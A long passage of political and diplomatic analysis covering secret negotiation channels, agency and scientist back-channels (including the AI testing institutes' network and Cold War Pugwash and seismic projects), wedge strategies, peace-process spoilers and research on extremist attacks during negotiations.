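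Israeli officers took part in the next negotiations, over withdrawal from Gaza and Jericho. The Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour told Wanis-St. John that the officers took a harder line because they had been excluded from the Oslo talks. But Asfour was describing his opponents' motives, and the officers might have been just as tough if they had been at Oslo. Israel's parliament endorsed the Oslo agreement by a small margin, and excluded groups on both sides turned against it, some of them violently.

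The leaders responded to this opposition with more secrecy. In January 1995 they opened another back channel, using summit meetings between Arafat and Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, as cover. The negotiators moved between hotels in different cities for nine months. When official delegations of about a hundred people each took over the details, some of the secret understandings never reached them properly. Uri Savir, one of the main Israeli negotiators, still believed the best ideas could be tested only in secret, but he admitted that the method had caused "a detachment from public opinion".

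Another group met in Stockholm and drafted terms on the postponed questions. Yossi Beilin, an Israeli minister, led it with Mahmoud Abbas of the PLO. Beilin says he told Peres about it but not the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. The group finished in October 1995. Days later, an Israeli opponent of the peace process murdered Rabin, and neither side thought it feasible to reveal the draft.

Wanis-St. John concludes that secret talks tend to produce early breakthroughs and then diminishing returns. A leader angers those he excluded if he carries out a secret agreement, and loses the other side's trust if he doesn't. The Israeli-Palestinian case fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Open talks had worked no better, the two sides were also carrying out their agreements in slow stages, and in 1996 Israeli voters elected a government opposed to the process.

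Northern Ireland's peace process also relied on secret channels. Intermediaries passed messages between the British government and Sinn Fein, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army, for about nine years before open negotiations began. During that time they brought in more groups, including most of the armed ones. These groups then reached the final agreement in open talks and campaigned for it in a referendum. Pruitt infers that secrecy is dangerous when it is used to make a quick, narrow agreement. The comparison is evidence against blaming secrecy alone, although the two conflicts may differ in many other ways.

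### When channels conflict

Leaders who run several channels may make contradictory offers. The usual remedy is one coordinator who reads every message and approves every instruction. Kissinger held that position in May 1971, but he couldn't give Smith sensible instructions without revealing what he was hiding. A coordinator therefore needs permission to brief the official chief negotiator. Preferably, the coordinator should not also be the secret negotiator, because nobody would then check his work.

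Telling more people about a secret channel increases the risk of leaks. Suppose that each person who knows about it has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it. With ten people, the risk of exposure is 18 per cent. Adding the chief negotiator and a technical expert raises it to 22 per cent, while a delegation of 100 would raise it to 87 per cent if everyone in it knew. On these invented figures, including the two people most likely to notice a drafting mistake adds little risk.

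A counterpart may also negotiate through whichever channel offers the best terms, which Wanis-St. John calls "channel shopping". Saeb Erekat, who negotiated for the PLO in both official and secret talks, complained that when the Israelis disliked what he told them officially, they went to his colleague Ahmed Qurei in secret. Nixon and Kissinger made a similar complaint when the Soviets formally proposed something in Vienna that Kissinger had already rejected.

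One defence against conflicts between channels is to let only one of them make offers, while the other explains positions and asks questions. But negotiators in the second channel then have less room to explore, and the counterpart may stop taking them seriously. The leaders can instead divide the subjects, for example by giving the secret envoys the main principles and the official delegation the numbers. This makes it harder to trade concessions across subjects, and the boundary may not hold. In SALT, the submarine question began as a detail but became an argument over whether Congress would accept the agreement.

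When it is unclear which message is binding, the envoys need a common written record. At the end of each round, they can write down what they have agreed, what they have only discussed and who still has to approve it. The record should be in both languages. After the announcement of May 1971, Kissinger found that the Russian text used "treaty" where the English had "agreement", and Dobrynin had to confirm the English version. However, a written record makes people more cautious, and leaders cannot easily deny a meeting if a newspaper obtains the notes.

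Leaders can prepare for leaks by deciding whom they will tell, in what order and when. The White House planned its disclosure in 1971, seeing Smith before Rogers so that Smith couldn't warn him, but it told them too late for their objections to change the text. Wanis-St. John recommends using secrecy early and then reducing it while leaders build public support. Reducing secrecy gives opponents more time to organise, and some agreements will fail as a result.

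A spare channel also offers some protection if the first is exposed, though it might contradict the first. In 1993 a journalist exposed a secret link between Britain and Martin McGuinness, a senior figure in Sinn Fein, and it had to close. The peace process continued through other intermediaries.

### When a second channel is worth its cost

A second channel makes sense if secrecy would remove the obstacle to agreement. In 1993 Israel and the PLO could not meet officially, but each had terms it was willing to offer the other. If no terms would satisfy both leaderships even in private, secret talks will only delay their finding that out. The outside party also needs evidence that the envoy speaks for the leadership, such as the confirmation Israel sought through Mubarak.

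The people who must carry out the agreement should be able to comment before its terms are final. If the envoys cannot risk telling them, the envoys should agree only on principles and leave the text to official negotiators who can change it. Smith's delegation could change the number of ABM sites but not the wording of the announcement.

Secret channels are best suited to agreements that a few people can carry out quickly. Once two governments have exchanged prisoners or letters of recognition, opponents find the exchange hard to reverse. If an agreement depends on years of cooperation from soldiers, police and voters, negotiators must eventually win their support, and secrecy delays that work. The Oslo timetable gave opponents on both sides five years to stop a final settlement.

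## Contacts between agencies, scientists and unofficial experts

The envoys in the SALT and Oslo talks mattered because a leader had sent or approved them. Other people deal with foreign governments without such a mandate. Agencies talk to their counterparts abroad, and scientists and retired officials meet to discuss problems their governments are stuck on. They can rarely commit a state to anything, but they may reach people an ambassador never meets.

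### Agencies that deal with each other directly

In 1974 the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of transgovernmental contact. In routine coordination, officials who handle the same subject in different countries exchange information and adjust their work to each other's. In a coalition, an agency allies with a foreign agency against rivals in its own government.

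Coordination can turn into a coalition, as the inspection example shows. If the regulators of countries A and B agree on a common form for inspectors, they are coordinating, and probably nobody else in either capital will care. But B's regulator accepts more inspection days than B's military does. It could ask A's regulator for a letter warning that A will stop recognising B's safety certificates unless inspectors see every site, and then show the military the letter as proof that refusing would lose B that recognition. The American negotiators who invited foreign pressure over oil imports before the Bonn summit did much the same.

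Coordination between agencies is fairly safe, but an agency can promise only what it already controls. A coalition between agencies might change national policy, but it carries some risk for both. If B's generals find out who asked for the letter, they can accuse B's regulator of working for foreigners, and B's leader may forbid further contact. A's foreign minister may also object that A's regulator made a threat he never approved.

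### The network of AI testing institutes

Government institutes that test advanced AI systems have coordinated since November 2024 through what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute (2026), its British member, lists member institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not on the list, so specialists from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have to meet elsewhere, often unofficially.

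In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that seemingly small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. This routine coordination matters because if two institutes get different results from the same model, their governments may argue about its dangers when they are really disagreeing about the test.

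In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain will coordinate the network. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members now emphasise rigorous, comparable testing methods over institutional safety frameworks. They met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, to discuss the science of evaluation.

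A narrower purpose may help governments that disagree about regulation keep working together, since they can all use better tests. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025, when their governments' priorities changed. That suggests that political leaders decide the institutes' purpose, even if they leave the technical work alone.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes cannot bind their governments through the network. In its mission statement, they wrote that they "intend" to work together "in line with our mandates" and "plan" to share research results "as appropriate". That wording does not oblige a government to delay a model or accept another country's findings. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers, but they come from EU law. The institutes' main power is to inform, and even that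 depends on what developers let them test. If an institute thought its own ministry would ignore a warning, it could ask foreign institutes to repeat the test and publish the result, which Keohane and Nye would have called a coalition.

### How an unofficial idea reaches a government

Participants in Track 2 dialogue can't sign agreements for their governments, so their influence depends on officials. For a meeting to change a policy, a participant must come away convinced of something new, reach an influential official, and persuade that official, who must then win the argument inside the government. If each of these four steps had an independent one-in-two chance, about one meeting in sixteen would change a policy.

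Track 2 dialogue may still be worth funding despite those odds. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, suggests that a few large successes may account for most of its value. Rani adds that repeated meetings might also help, because participants learn about each other's intentions and weapons, which may make each side more confident that the other will keep an agreement.

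Much of the evidence comes from Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University. His book *Unarmed Forces* examines how Western scientists and peace activists affected Soviet policy from Khrushchev's time to the early 1990s. Their best-known meetings were the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

### Missile defence before the ABM Treaty

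A smaller group called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study grew out of Pugwash. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to its archive, records that Americans began organising it in 1961 and got money from the Ford Foundation in 1963. Paul Doty, a Harvard scientist, chaired the American side. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured the Academy's cooperation. The two sides first met in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, off the record.

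The Americans brought an argument against missile defence, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 100. The defence is almost useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the other has only 100 left to fire back, and the attacker's defence can stop them all. Both sides then have a reason to shoot first in a crisis. In calmer times, both will build more missiles so that enough would survive a first strike.

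The Soviet leadership at first opposed limits on missile defences, and Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected an American proposal for them in June 1967. That October Millionshchikov invited a small group of Americans to Moscow to discuss arms control in general and "the ABM race in particular", according to a secret, unevaluated American report in the National Security Archive, *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967). Doty (1967) wrote to Millionshchikov before the trip, and the text sent with his letter warned that both countries were being driven into a new round of the arms race.

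The participants met for three days at the end of December. The Americans included Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, George Rathjens of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, and Jack Ruina, a former director of the institute. Henry Kissinger also attended, and the National Security Archive lists him as a Harvard professor and White House consultant. His presence put the meeting close to Track 1.5. The Soviet participants included Millionshchikov, the physicist Lev Artsimovich and Aleksandr Shchukin, a radar specialist. Thirteen months later Kissinger was national security adviser, and Shchukin went on to join the Soviet delegation to SALT. Some of the scientists kept their access. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, one American recalls talking to Kissinger in his office before going to Moscow.

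By the end of 1970 the Soviet government had reversed its position and wanted SALT to limit only missile defences. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in Physics Today's *Arms control physics*, credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to change its position. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) quotes a 1972 draft memorandum in which Millionshchikov traced six treaties to Pugwash proposals. He explained that participants knew the problems well and could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that handled them. He was reporting to his own Academy on a movement in which he was a leading figure, so his list of six treaties probably overstates its influence. His description of how the information travelled is more useful, because it matches what is known about who attended Pugwash meetings.

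Soviet leaders had other reasons to limit missile defences. Evangelista notes that the two arsenals had become roughly equal and that the arms race was expensive. A limit would also stop an American system that Moscow might have struggled to match. Rani doubts that the Pugwash discussions were necessary for the treaty but thinks they made a very significant contribution. However, as one reader of that study objected, Rani also considers it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits without being convinced that the technology was destabilising. The scientists may therefore have supplied a good argument for limits that Soviet leaders would have accepted anyway.

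Kubbig (1998) draws on sources that earlier scholars had not systematically examined and describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers who kept communication open even during the Vietnam War. Keeping communication open is a smaller achievement than changing Soviet doctrine, and it is easier to document.

### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. The treaty still allowed those because the United States wanted up to five foreign inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would not accept them. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined. American opponents of a ban had long argued that the Soviets could hide explosions.

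Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, had better access to Gorbachev than any American could have obtained. He had travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power. He also knew American physicists. After Reagan announced a plan for space-based missile defences in 1983, Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists that exchanged visits with the Federation of American Scientists, a disarmament group chaired by von Hippel.

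*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a memoir by three of the participants, describes what followed. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and said, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." Von Hippel offered to look for Western partners. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan, which he presented at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov spent a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed.

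The agreement of 28 May provided for three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the agreement was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The American team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July with instruments that could record higher frequencies than ordinary earthquake studies used. This made it easier to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

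Velikhov did need permission, and the CPSU Central Committee gave it on the day the Americans arrived. Its resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), endorsed the project and put him in charge of the Soviet side. The Committee accepted a memorandum of 25 June whose signatories included the foreign minister, the defence minister and the minister responsible for building nuclear weapons. It also told the party's propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from a monitoring station.

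*An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), written after Velikhov's death, describes strong opposition in the Politburo and implies that the NRDC succeeded by moving quickly. Speed may have helped, but the dates suggest that the main ministries had agreed two weeks before the equipment arrived.

One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific reasons for the experiments, but thought the work could still be valuable. In July, the Soviet government had not yet decided whether the Americans could keep recording if Soviet tests resumed (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Cochran suspected that it didn't want precise measurements of its explosions.

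The effect in Washington was quick but incomplete. On 8 August Representative Edward Markey displayed the first seismogram on the floor of the House, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviets did the same. Such a measure lacked enough support in the Senate until 1992.

Gorbachev was already committed to a test ban, even without the agreement. Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 probably influenced Gorbachev's decisions to extend the moratorium and support the seismic project. The American negotiator Paul Nitze suggested instead that Moscow had become more open because it had decided it would learn more from inspections than Washington would. Evangelista replies that some of the most important visits were one-sided. In 1987, for instance, Velikhov took members of Congress to a Siberian radar that Washington said violated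 the ABM Treaty, and no Soviet inspectors went to an American site in return.

The scientists gave Gorbachev a way to show what he wanted without depending on the Reagan administration, and the documentary evidence for this is much better than the evidence about missile defence in the 1960s. They probably didn't change what he wanted.

### Access in centralised and open governments

The seismic project needed approval in both countries. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave a few of them privileged access, while American scientists competed with many other groups. This difference helps explain Evangelista's main finding. An outsider had little hope of influencing Soviet policy without an ally like Velikhov, but needed very few people to agree once he had one.

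| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the project | One Central Committee resolution | Separate decisions on export licences, visas and the use of federal land |
| Arrival of the other side's seismologists | July 1986, six weeks after the agreement | 1988 |
| Halt to testing | Gorbachev announced one in August 1985 | The House voted for one in 1986; it became law in 1992 |

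Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) notes that most senior American officials were unenthusiastic about the project but had little effect on it. Middle- and lower-ranking officials followed their usual procedures, so exports of sensitive equipment went fairly smoothly while routine visas ran into trouble. The NRDC's chairman had contacts in the administration who helped speed up permits.

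Velikhov used his access to Gorbachev to win backing for an unusual test. For one day in July 1989, he borrowed a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear-armed missile so that Soviet and American physicists could try out ways of detecting warheads. Yuli Khariton, the senior Soviet bomb designer, had objected. In the United States, someone of Khariton's standing could have taken his objection to Congress or the newspapers.

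When Soviet politics opened up after 1989, scientists who favoured disarmament could campaign more freely, but Evangelista finds that they became less effective at getting their policies carried out. Their opponents could speak more freely too. Military officers in the new legislature defended nuclear testing, and American supporters of missile defence began to cite Soviet military writers who seemed to agree with them. Jack Snyder had observed that hawks on both sides could help each other during the Cold War "just by giving belligerent speeches", and now they could also cooperate in person.

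The new openness helped opponents of nuclear testing as well as the hawks. A mass movement in Kazakhstan campaigned against the Semipalatinsk test site, and by the spring of 1990 the Soviet government was planning to close it. In the United States, members of the same network of scientists gained influence in the early 1990s and, in Evangelista's view, did much to persuade President Clinton to reverse his predecessors' policy on testing. Outsiders can therefore get an open government to adopt their ideas, but they need more time and allies in more places than with a closed one.

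Evangelista's explanation rests heavily on one country in a decade when its economy, ideology and borders were all changing, so it is hard to isolate the effect of political structure. It also depends on a receptive leader. The Politburo could admit American seismologists in six weeks, but it had also exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to a closed city for denouncing the war in Afghanistan. If a leader can adopt a policy without much argument, he or his successor can drop it just as easily.

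### Reasons for doubt

People who accept invitations to such meetings may already agree with each other. In 1983 Velikhov's committee asked American scientists whether they had changed their minds about missile defence, and the Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. Both groups opposed Reagan's plan before they met. They could still work out joint projects, but neither had to persuade the other, and neither government could learn much from their agreement about what the other government would accept. The talks of the 1960s are a better test of persuasion because the Soviet government then favoured missile defence, though some of the Soviet scientists who attended may not have.

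Some participants also speak for their state. When the head of Pugwash proposed a meeting on nuclear tests in January 1960, the president of the Soviet Academy asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the party's Secretariat considered the request. An American at such a meeting could not assume that a Soviet colleague was giving his own opinion. But the party might also listen to a delegate it had approved when he returned home. A scientist who thought entirely independently of the party might have been more honest, but he might have had nobody to report to.

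The objection that influence can't be proved is harder to answer. Nobody can run a randomised trial of Track 2 diplomacy, and Rani points out that the conditions that make governments more willing to agree also make unofficial meetings more likely. Studying Pugwash because it seems to have succeeded makes the problem worse, since it leaves out the meetings that failed. Rani replies that the study was meant to find out how much such meetings can achieve at their best, and that it can't show how often they achieve that much.

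Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few thin accounts of the economic pressures. The Soviet Union could not comfortably afford the arms race, regardless of what its scientists heard from Americans.

It is hard to assign credit for the end of the Soviet campaign against Reagan's space weapons. For several years Moscow refused deep cuts in nuclear missiles unless the United States kept to the ABM Treaty. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told an audience in Moscow that the cuts should come first, because Americans would lose interest in space weapons once both sides were disarming. Velikhov and his colleague Roald Sagdeev made similar arguments to Gorbachev in private. Sakharov, back from exile, made the case publicly at a Moscow forum in February 1987, and von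 Hippel and colleagues believe that this helped to persuade the Politburo. Yet Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, wrote in his memoirs that he was still insisting on the condition that December, when Shevardnadze was ready to drop it. Economic pressure can explain why Gorbachev wanted cuts badly enough to give way, but it explains less well why he came to believe what at least three physicists had told him, that giving way was safe.

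## Favouring one faction and the response of the others

Velikhov already had Gorbachev's confidence when American scientists began working with him, so his rivals could do little about the collaboration. Most factions are less secure, and an outside party that helps one of them gives the others a reason to resist.

The outside party may want to strengthen supporters of a deal, split a coalition that opposes it, or replace the counterpart's leaders. In the invented dispute over inspection days, country A could give B's regulator evidence to use against the military's objections, offer B's air force something it wants in return for no longer backing the army's refusal, or help an opposition party win B's next election.

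These aims can conflict. To carry out a deal, B's government needs enough authority to make the army open its sites, and A weakens that authority if it sets the services against each other. The political scientists Kydd and Walter observe in *The Strategies of Terrorism* that a united rebel movement may be stronger than a divided one, but it can also make a peace agreement and carry it out. A leader who suspects that A wants to replace him has little reason to sign anything.

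New leaders sometimes make agreement possible. Stedman (2000) says in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* that a settlement of Zimbabwe's civil war became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as the country's leader. That doesn't mean outsiders can bring about such a change, or that they will prefer the successor.

### Wedge strategies

A *wedge strategy* is an attempt to weaken an opposing coalition by treating some of its members better than others. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, the political scientist Timothy Crawford argues that the most consequential wedge strategies states use against each other's alliances rely on selective accommodation, the use of concessions, compensation and other inducements to detach and neutralise a potential adversary. Crawford (2022), in *The Power to Divide*, surveys diplomacy around both world wars and concludes that states do best when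 they credibly accommodate their enemies' allies or likely allies.

One of Crawford's cases is Spain in 1940 and 1941. General Franco had won the Spanish civil war with German and Italian help, and Germany seemed to be winning the new war, yet Spain did not join it. Britain controlled the sea routes that brought Spain food and fuel, so it had something to offer. In *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41*, Crawford calls Britain's wedge strategy a necessary cause of Spain's position. That is a strong claim, because Hitler's refusal to promise Franco the French colonies and large supplies he asked for could also help explain it.

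A concession can split a coalition only if the favoured member can change sides. Suppose staying in the coalition is worth 10 to a member, and an outside party offers it something worth 12 to leave. If there is a 60 per cent chance that its old partners will punish it, and punishment would leave it 5 worse off, leaving is worth only 9 on average, which is less than staying. The outside party can offer more or provide protection. It can also ask for less, as Britain did when it sought Spain's neutrality rather than its help, since partners may punish neutrality less severely than changing sides.

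If a member depends on its partners for its survival, no realistic offer will persuade it to break with them, and whatever it receives may strengthen the whole coalition. The missiles that the United States sold to supposed Iranian moderates strengthened Iran's war effort, whichever faction arranged the sale. The favoured member must also believe that the outside party will keep rewarding it after the coalition has broken up, when the outside party no longer needs to.

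The Rising Powers Initiative summarises a theory that states trying to split an alliance usually prefer to offer rewards. According to the theory, they turn to coercion when the alliance gravely threatens them and they lack the means to win over one of its members with rewards. The theory draws on American policy towards the alliance between China and the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. Yin and Papa, in *Designing Wedge Strategies*, examine American policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and in the Indo-Pacific, and argue that scholars need to rethink what makes wedge strategies effective.

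All this research is about states, which can leave an alliance and continue to exist. A ministry can only stop supporting another ministry in a particular dispute, so an outside party is more likely to split ministries over one decision than to separate them permanently.

### Spoilers and how to respond to them

A *spoiler* is a faction that tries to wreck an agreement it believes threatens its power or aims. Stedman applies the word only to leaders and parties who use violence against a peace process in a civil war, and only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed to peace. Some spoilers sign the agreement and then quietly fail to carry it out, while those outside it tend to attack openly.

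He sorts spoilers mainly by what they want, and recommends a different response to each type.

| Type | Aims | Recommended response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A share of power, redress of a grievance or safety for followers | Meet the demand, if the other parties can accept it | Threats may provoke more violence |
| Greedy | Aims that grow when the costs and risks are low and shrink when they are high | Set rules, then reward and punish consistently over a long period | Concessions alone encourage new demands |
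| Total | Complete power, with no willingness to compromise | Defeat or isolate the spoiler | Concessions make it stronger |

A group may refuse to negotiate over even a limited aim, and may make great sacrifices for it. Stedman favours what he calls the departing-train strategy for isolating a total spoiler. International organisers announce that the peace process will go ahead on a fixed date with or without the spoiler, and they protect those who take part. In Cambodia they tied the date to an election. The Khmer Rouge had signed the peace agreement but refused to demobilise its soldiers and boycotted the vote, and the process went on without it.

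Stedman thinks mediators make concessions too readily, often before working out what sort of spoiler they face. In Angola in 1992, Jonas Savimbi rejected the result of a UN-monitored election and returned to war. The mediators continued to offer him a role in negotiations. About 300,000 people died in the renewed fighting.

Rwanda had two spoilers at once. In August 1993 President Juvénal Habyarimana agreed to share power with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel force. The United States and France wanted to include the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists, in the government, but the Front vetoed this. The agreement contained no plan for dealing with the CDR.

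Habyarimana then delayed forming the new government, and the UN tried to pressure him by threatening to withdraw its peacekeepers. In January 1994 a defector told the peacekeepers' commander about a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that the force would leave. The extremists therefore wanted the withdrawal the UN was threatening. Stedman concludes that the threat put pressure on Habyarimana but emboldened the CDR. In the genocide that followed, more than 800,000 people died in less than three months.

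Stedman's advice depends on identifying the type of spoiler correctly, and analysts disagreed about Habyarimana. He may have been an extremist who signed for tactical reasons, or he may have feared that his own followers would attack him if he complied. Stedman's five cases are too few to test the typology, and his labels depend on his reading of each group's intentions. If Savimbi had accepted the election result, an observer might have called him a limited spoiler. An outside party can watch what happens after a first concession, because a greedy spoiler is likely to ask for more, but that concession should be something the outside party can accept losing.

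Outsiders may also create the opposition they face. An article summarised in GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* argues that imposed or badly designed peace processes can encourage spoiling. In *Fighting over Peace* (2016), Andrew Reiter finds that spoiling threatens peace only under specific conditions and often exposes flaws in an agreement, which can lead the parties to recommit to it and strengthen the peace in the long term.

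### Why extremists attack during negotiations

*Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) uses a game-theoretic model to explain when extremist attacks succeed in ending negotiations. In the model, a government negotiating with moderates wants to know whether they will restrain the extremists on their own side. It can't easily see how hard the moderates are trying, but it can see attacks, so it treats an attack as evidence that the moderates can't be trusted. Extremists who want to stop the deal attack in order to create that distrust.

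The government learns more about the moderates' intentions from an attack when they seem strong enough to have prevented it, because the government then suspects that they chose not to. It learns little if they seem too weak to have stopped the attack.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the government will continue only while it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the moderates are trustworthy. If they are trustworthy, the chance of an attack in a given month is 20 per cent if they are strong and 70 per cent if they are weak. If they are untrustworthy, it is 80 per cent in either case. By Bayes' rule, an attack multiplies the odds that they are trustworthy by 20/80 if they are strong and by 70/80 if they are weak.

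| Trust before the attack | Trust afterwards, strong moderates | Trust afterwards, weak moderates |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 23% | 52% |
| 60% | 27% | 57% |
| 75% | 43% | 72% |
| 90% | 69% | 89% |

When the moderates are strong, one extremist attack ends the negotiations if the government's initial trust in them is between 50 and 80 per cent. When they are weak, an attack ends the negotiations only if initial trust is below about 53 per cent. Extremists gain most by attacking when the government trusts the moderates just enough to negotiate, because with less trust there is no deal to wreck and with much more the deal survives.

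The example leaves out the possibility that the government thinks the moderates are honest but doubts they can deliver on a deal, and refuses it for that reason. It also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, while real extremists choose when to attack. A government that expects an attack whenever a deal is close should learn less about the moderates from one.

Kydd and Walter apply their argument to the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations after the Oslo talks. Hamas's attacks coincided with the ratification and implementation of agreements, and increased before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001. Kydd and Walter think the attacks were especially effective after Arafat's election victory in 1996, when he looked strong enough to stop them. The timing fits their argument but may have other explanations. For example, Israel had killed a leading Hamas bomb-maker in January 1996, and some of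 the attacks that followed may have been revenge.

They also cite the Iranian radicals who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Three days earlier, Iran's prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, had met the American national security adviser, and photographers had captured their handshake. The radicals were also angry that the United States had admitted the deposed shah, so the handshake may not have been their main reason.

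Outside monitors can reduce the damage by reporting what the moderates did. Suppose an attack has cut trust in strong moderates from 60 to 27 per cent, and monitors then confirm that the moderates arrested the people responsible. If trustworthy moderates would make the arrests nine times in ten and untrustworthy ones three times in ten, trust recovers to 53 per cent and the negotiations can go on. Kydd and Walter also recommend limiting how much power either side gains from the agreement and having another state enforce it.

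Kydd and Walter use *outbidding* for violence meant to convince a group's own public that it is a more determined champion than its rivals. People may support such a group because a hard-line negotiator might get a better deal, much as Schelling argued, or because they fear that leaders in office will sell out. Kydd and Walter suggest giving concessions to the non-violent rivals, so that the public can see moderation getting results.

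Governments may instead reward the more violent factions. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, used monthly data on African civil wars and found that rebel groups were more likely to get negotiations, and received more concessions, when they carried out more terrorist attacks. A group that can carry out many attacks may also be strong in other ways, which would give a government a separate reason to negotiate. Even so, excluded groups could reasonably conclude that violence will get them into negotiations.

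### Research on divided movements

*Negotiation in the Shadow of an Extremist Threat* (Best, 2012), a doctoral dissertation, argues that factions often differ more in what they want than in how badly they want it. Calling the included faction moderate and the excluded one extremist can therefore be misleading. Fatah, the largest group in the PLO, and Hamas both want a Palestinian state, but Fatah wants a secular one and Hamas a religious one. An excluded group fears that its rival will use the government's concessions to favour its own members and policies.

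Best's formal model assumes that each faction gets some benefit from territory its rival controls, and more when their aims are similar. Suppose a government gives one faction 40 per cent of a disputed territory. The other might value this as much as holding 36 per cent itself if their aims nearly match, but only 8 per cent if they differ sharply. In the second case, it has much more reason to keep fighting. It may also attack its rival. Best finds that violence between Palestinian groups tended to rise after negotiations with Israel.

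Best also finds support for the idea that governments choose a negotiating partner more for its strength than for its moderation. A government can exploit the mistrust between factions to weaken the movement and eventually get peace on better terms. The evidence comes from four periods of a single conflict, so the findings may not apply to other conflicts.

In *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011), Kathleen Cunningham found that governments made concessions to divided self-determination movements at a much higher rate than to united ones, but that concessions to united movements seemed to settle disputes better. She later found that more divided movements were also more likely to end up in civil war with the state.

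David Cunningham's *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) found that civil wars last longer when more of the combatants can block a settlement. Each additional veto player narrows the range of possible agreements and makes it harder to judge what the others will accept. Each also has a reason to hold out, because the last to sign can demand the largest concessions.

These results seem to support including every group. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, tested that idea on 82 peace agreements in 40 conflicts, using data on fighting from 1989 to 2004. Nilsson counted peace as broken when fighting between a government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year. The results are hazard ratios, where 2 means the risk of renewed fighting doubles and 1 means it does not change.

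| Fighting measured | Comparison | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Between signatories | Agreements that exclude a group, against agreements that include all | 0.75 (not significant) |
| Anywhere in the conflict | Agreements that exclude a group, against agreements that include all | 1.84 (significant) |
| Between the government and one group | Excluded groups, against groups that signed | 2.00 (significant) |
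| Between the government and a group that signed | Years when an excluded group is fighting, against other years | 1.05 (not significant) |

Excluded groups often keep fighting, but Nilsson found no sign that this makes the signatories return to war. Nilsson suggests that signatories know who is missing and already expect trouble when they sign. In Colombia, a rebel group called the EPL made peace with the government in 1991. By Nilsson's measure that peace lasted 13 years, although two larger groups, FARC and the ELN, fought throughout. Nilsson estimates that peace lasts about eight years with a group that signed and about two years with a group that did not.

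The finding about signatories is uncertain. In a separate analysis of each government-group pair, Nilsson also compared signatories of partial agreements with signatories of inclusive ones, and got a ratio of 1.14. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.6, so exclusion might halve the signatories' risk or more than double it. The study also covers only signed agreements, so it omits any negotiations that an extremist attack ended before signing, as in Kydd and Walter's model.

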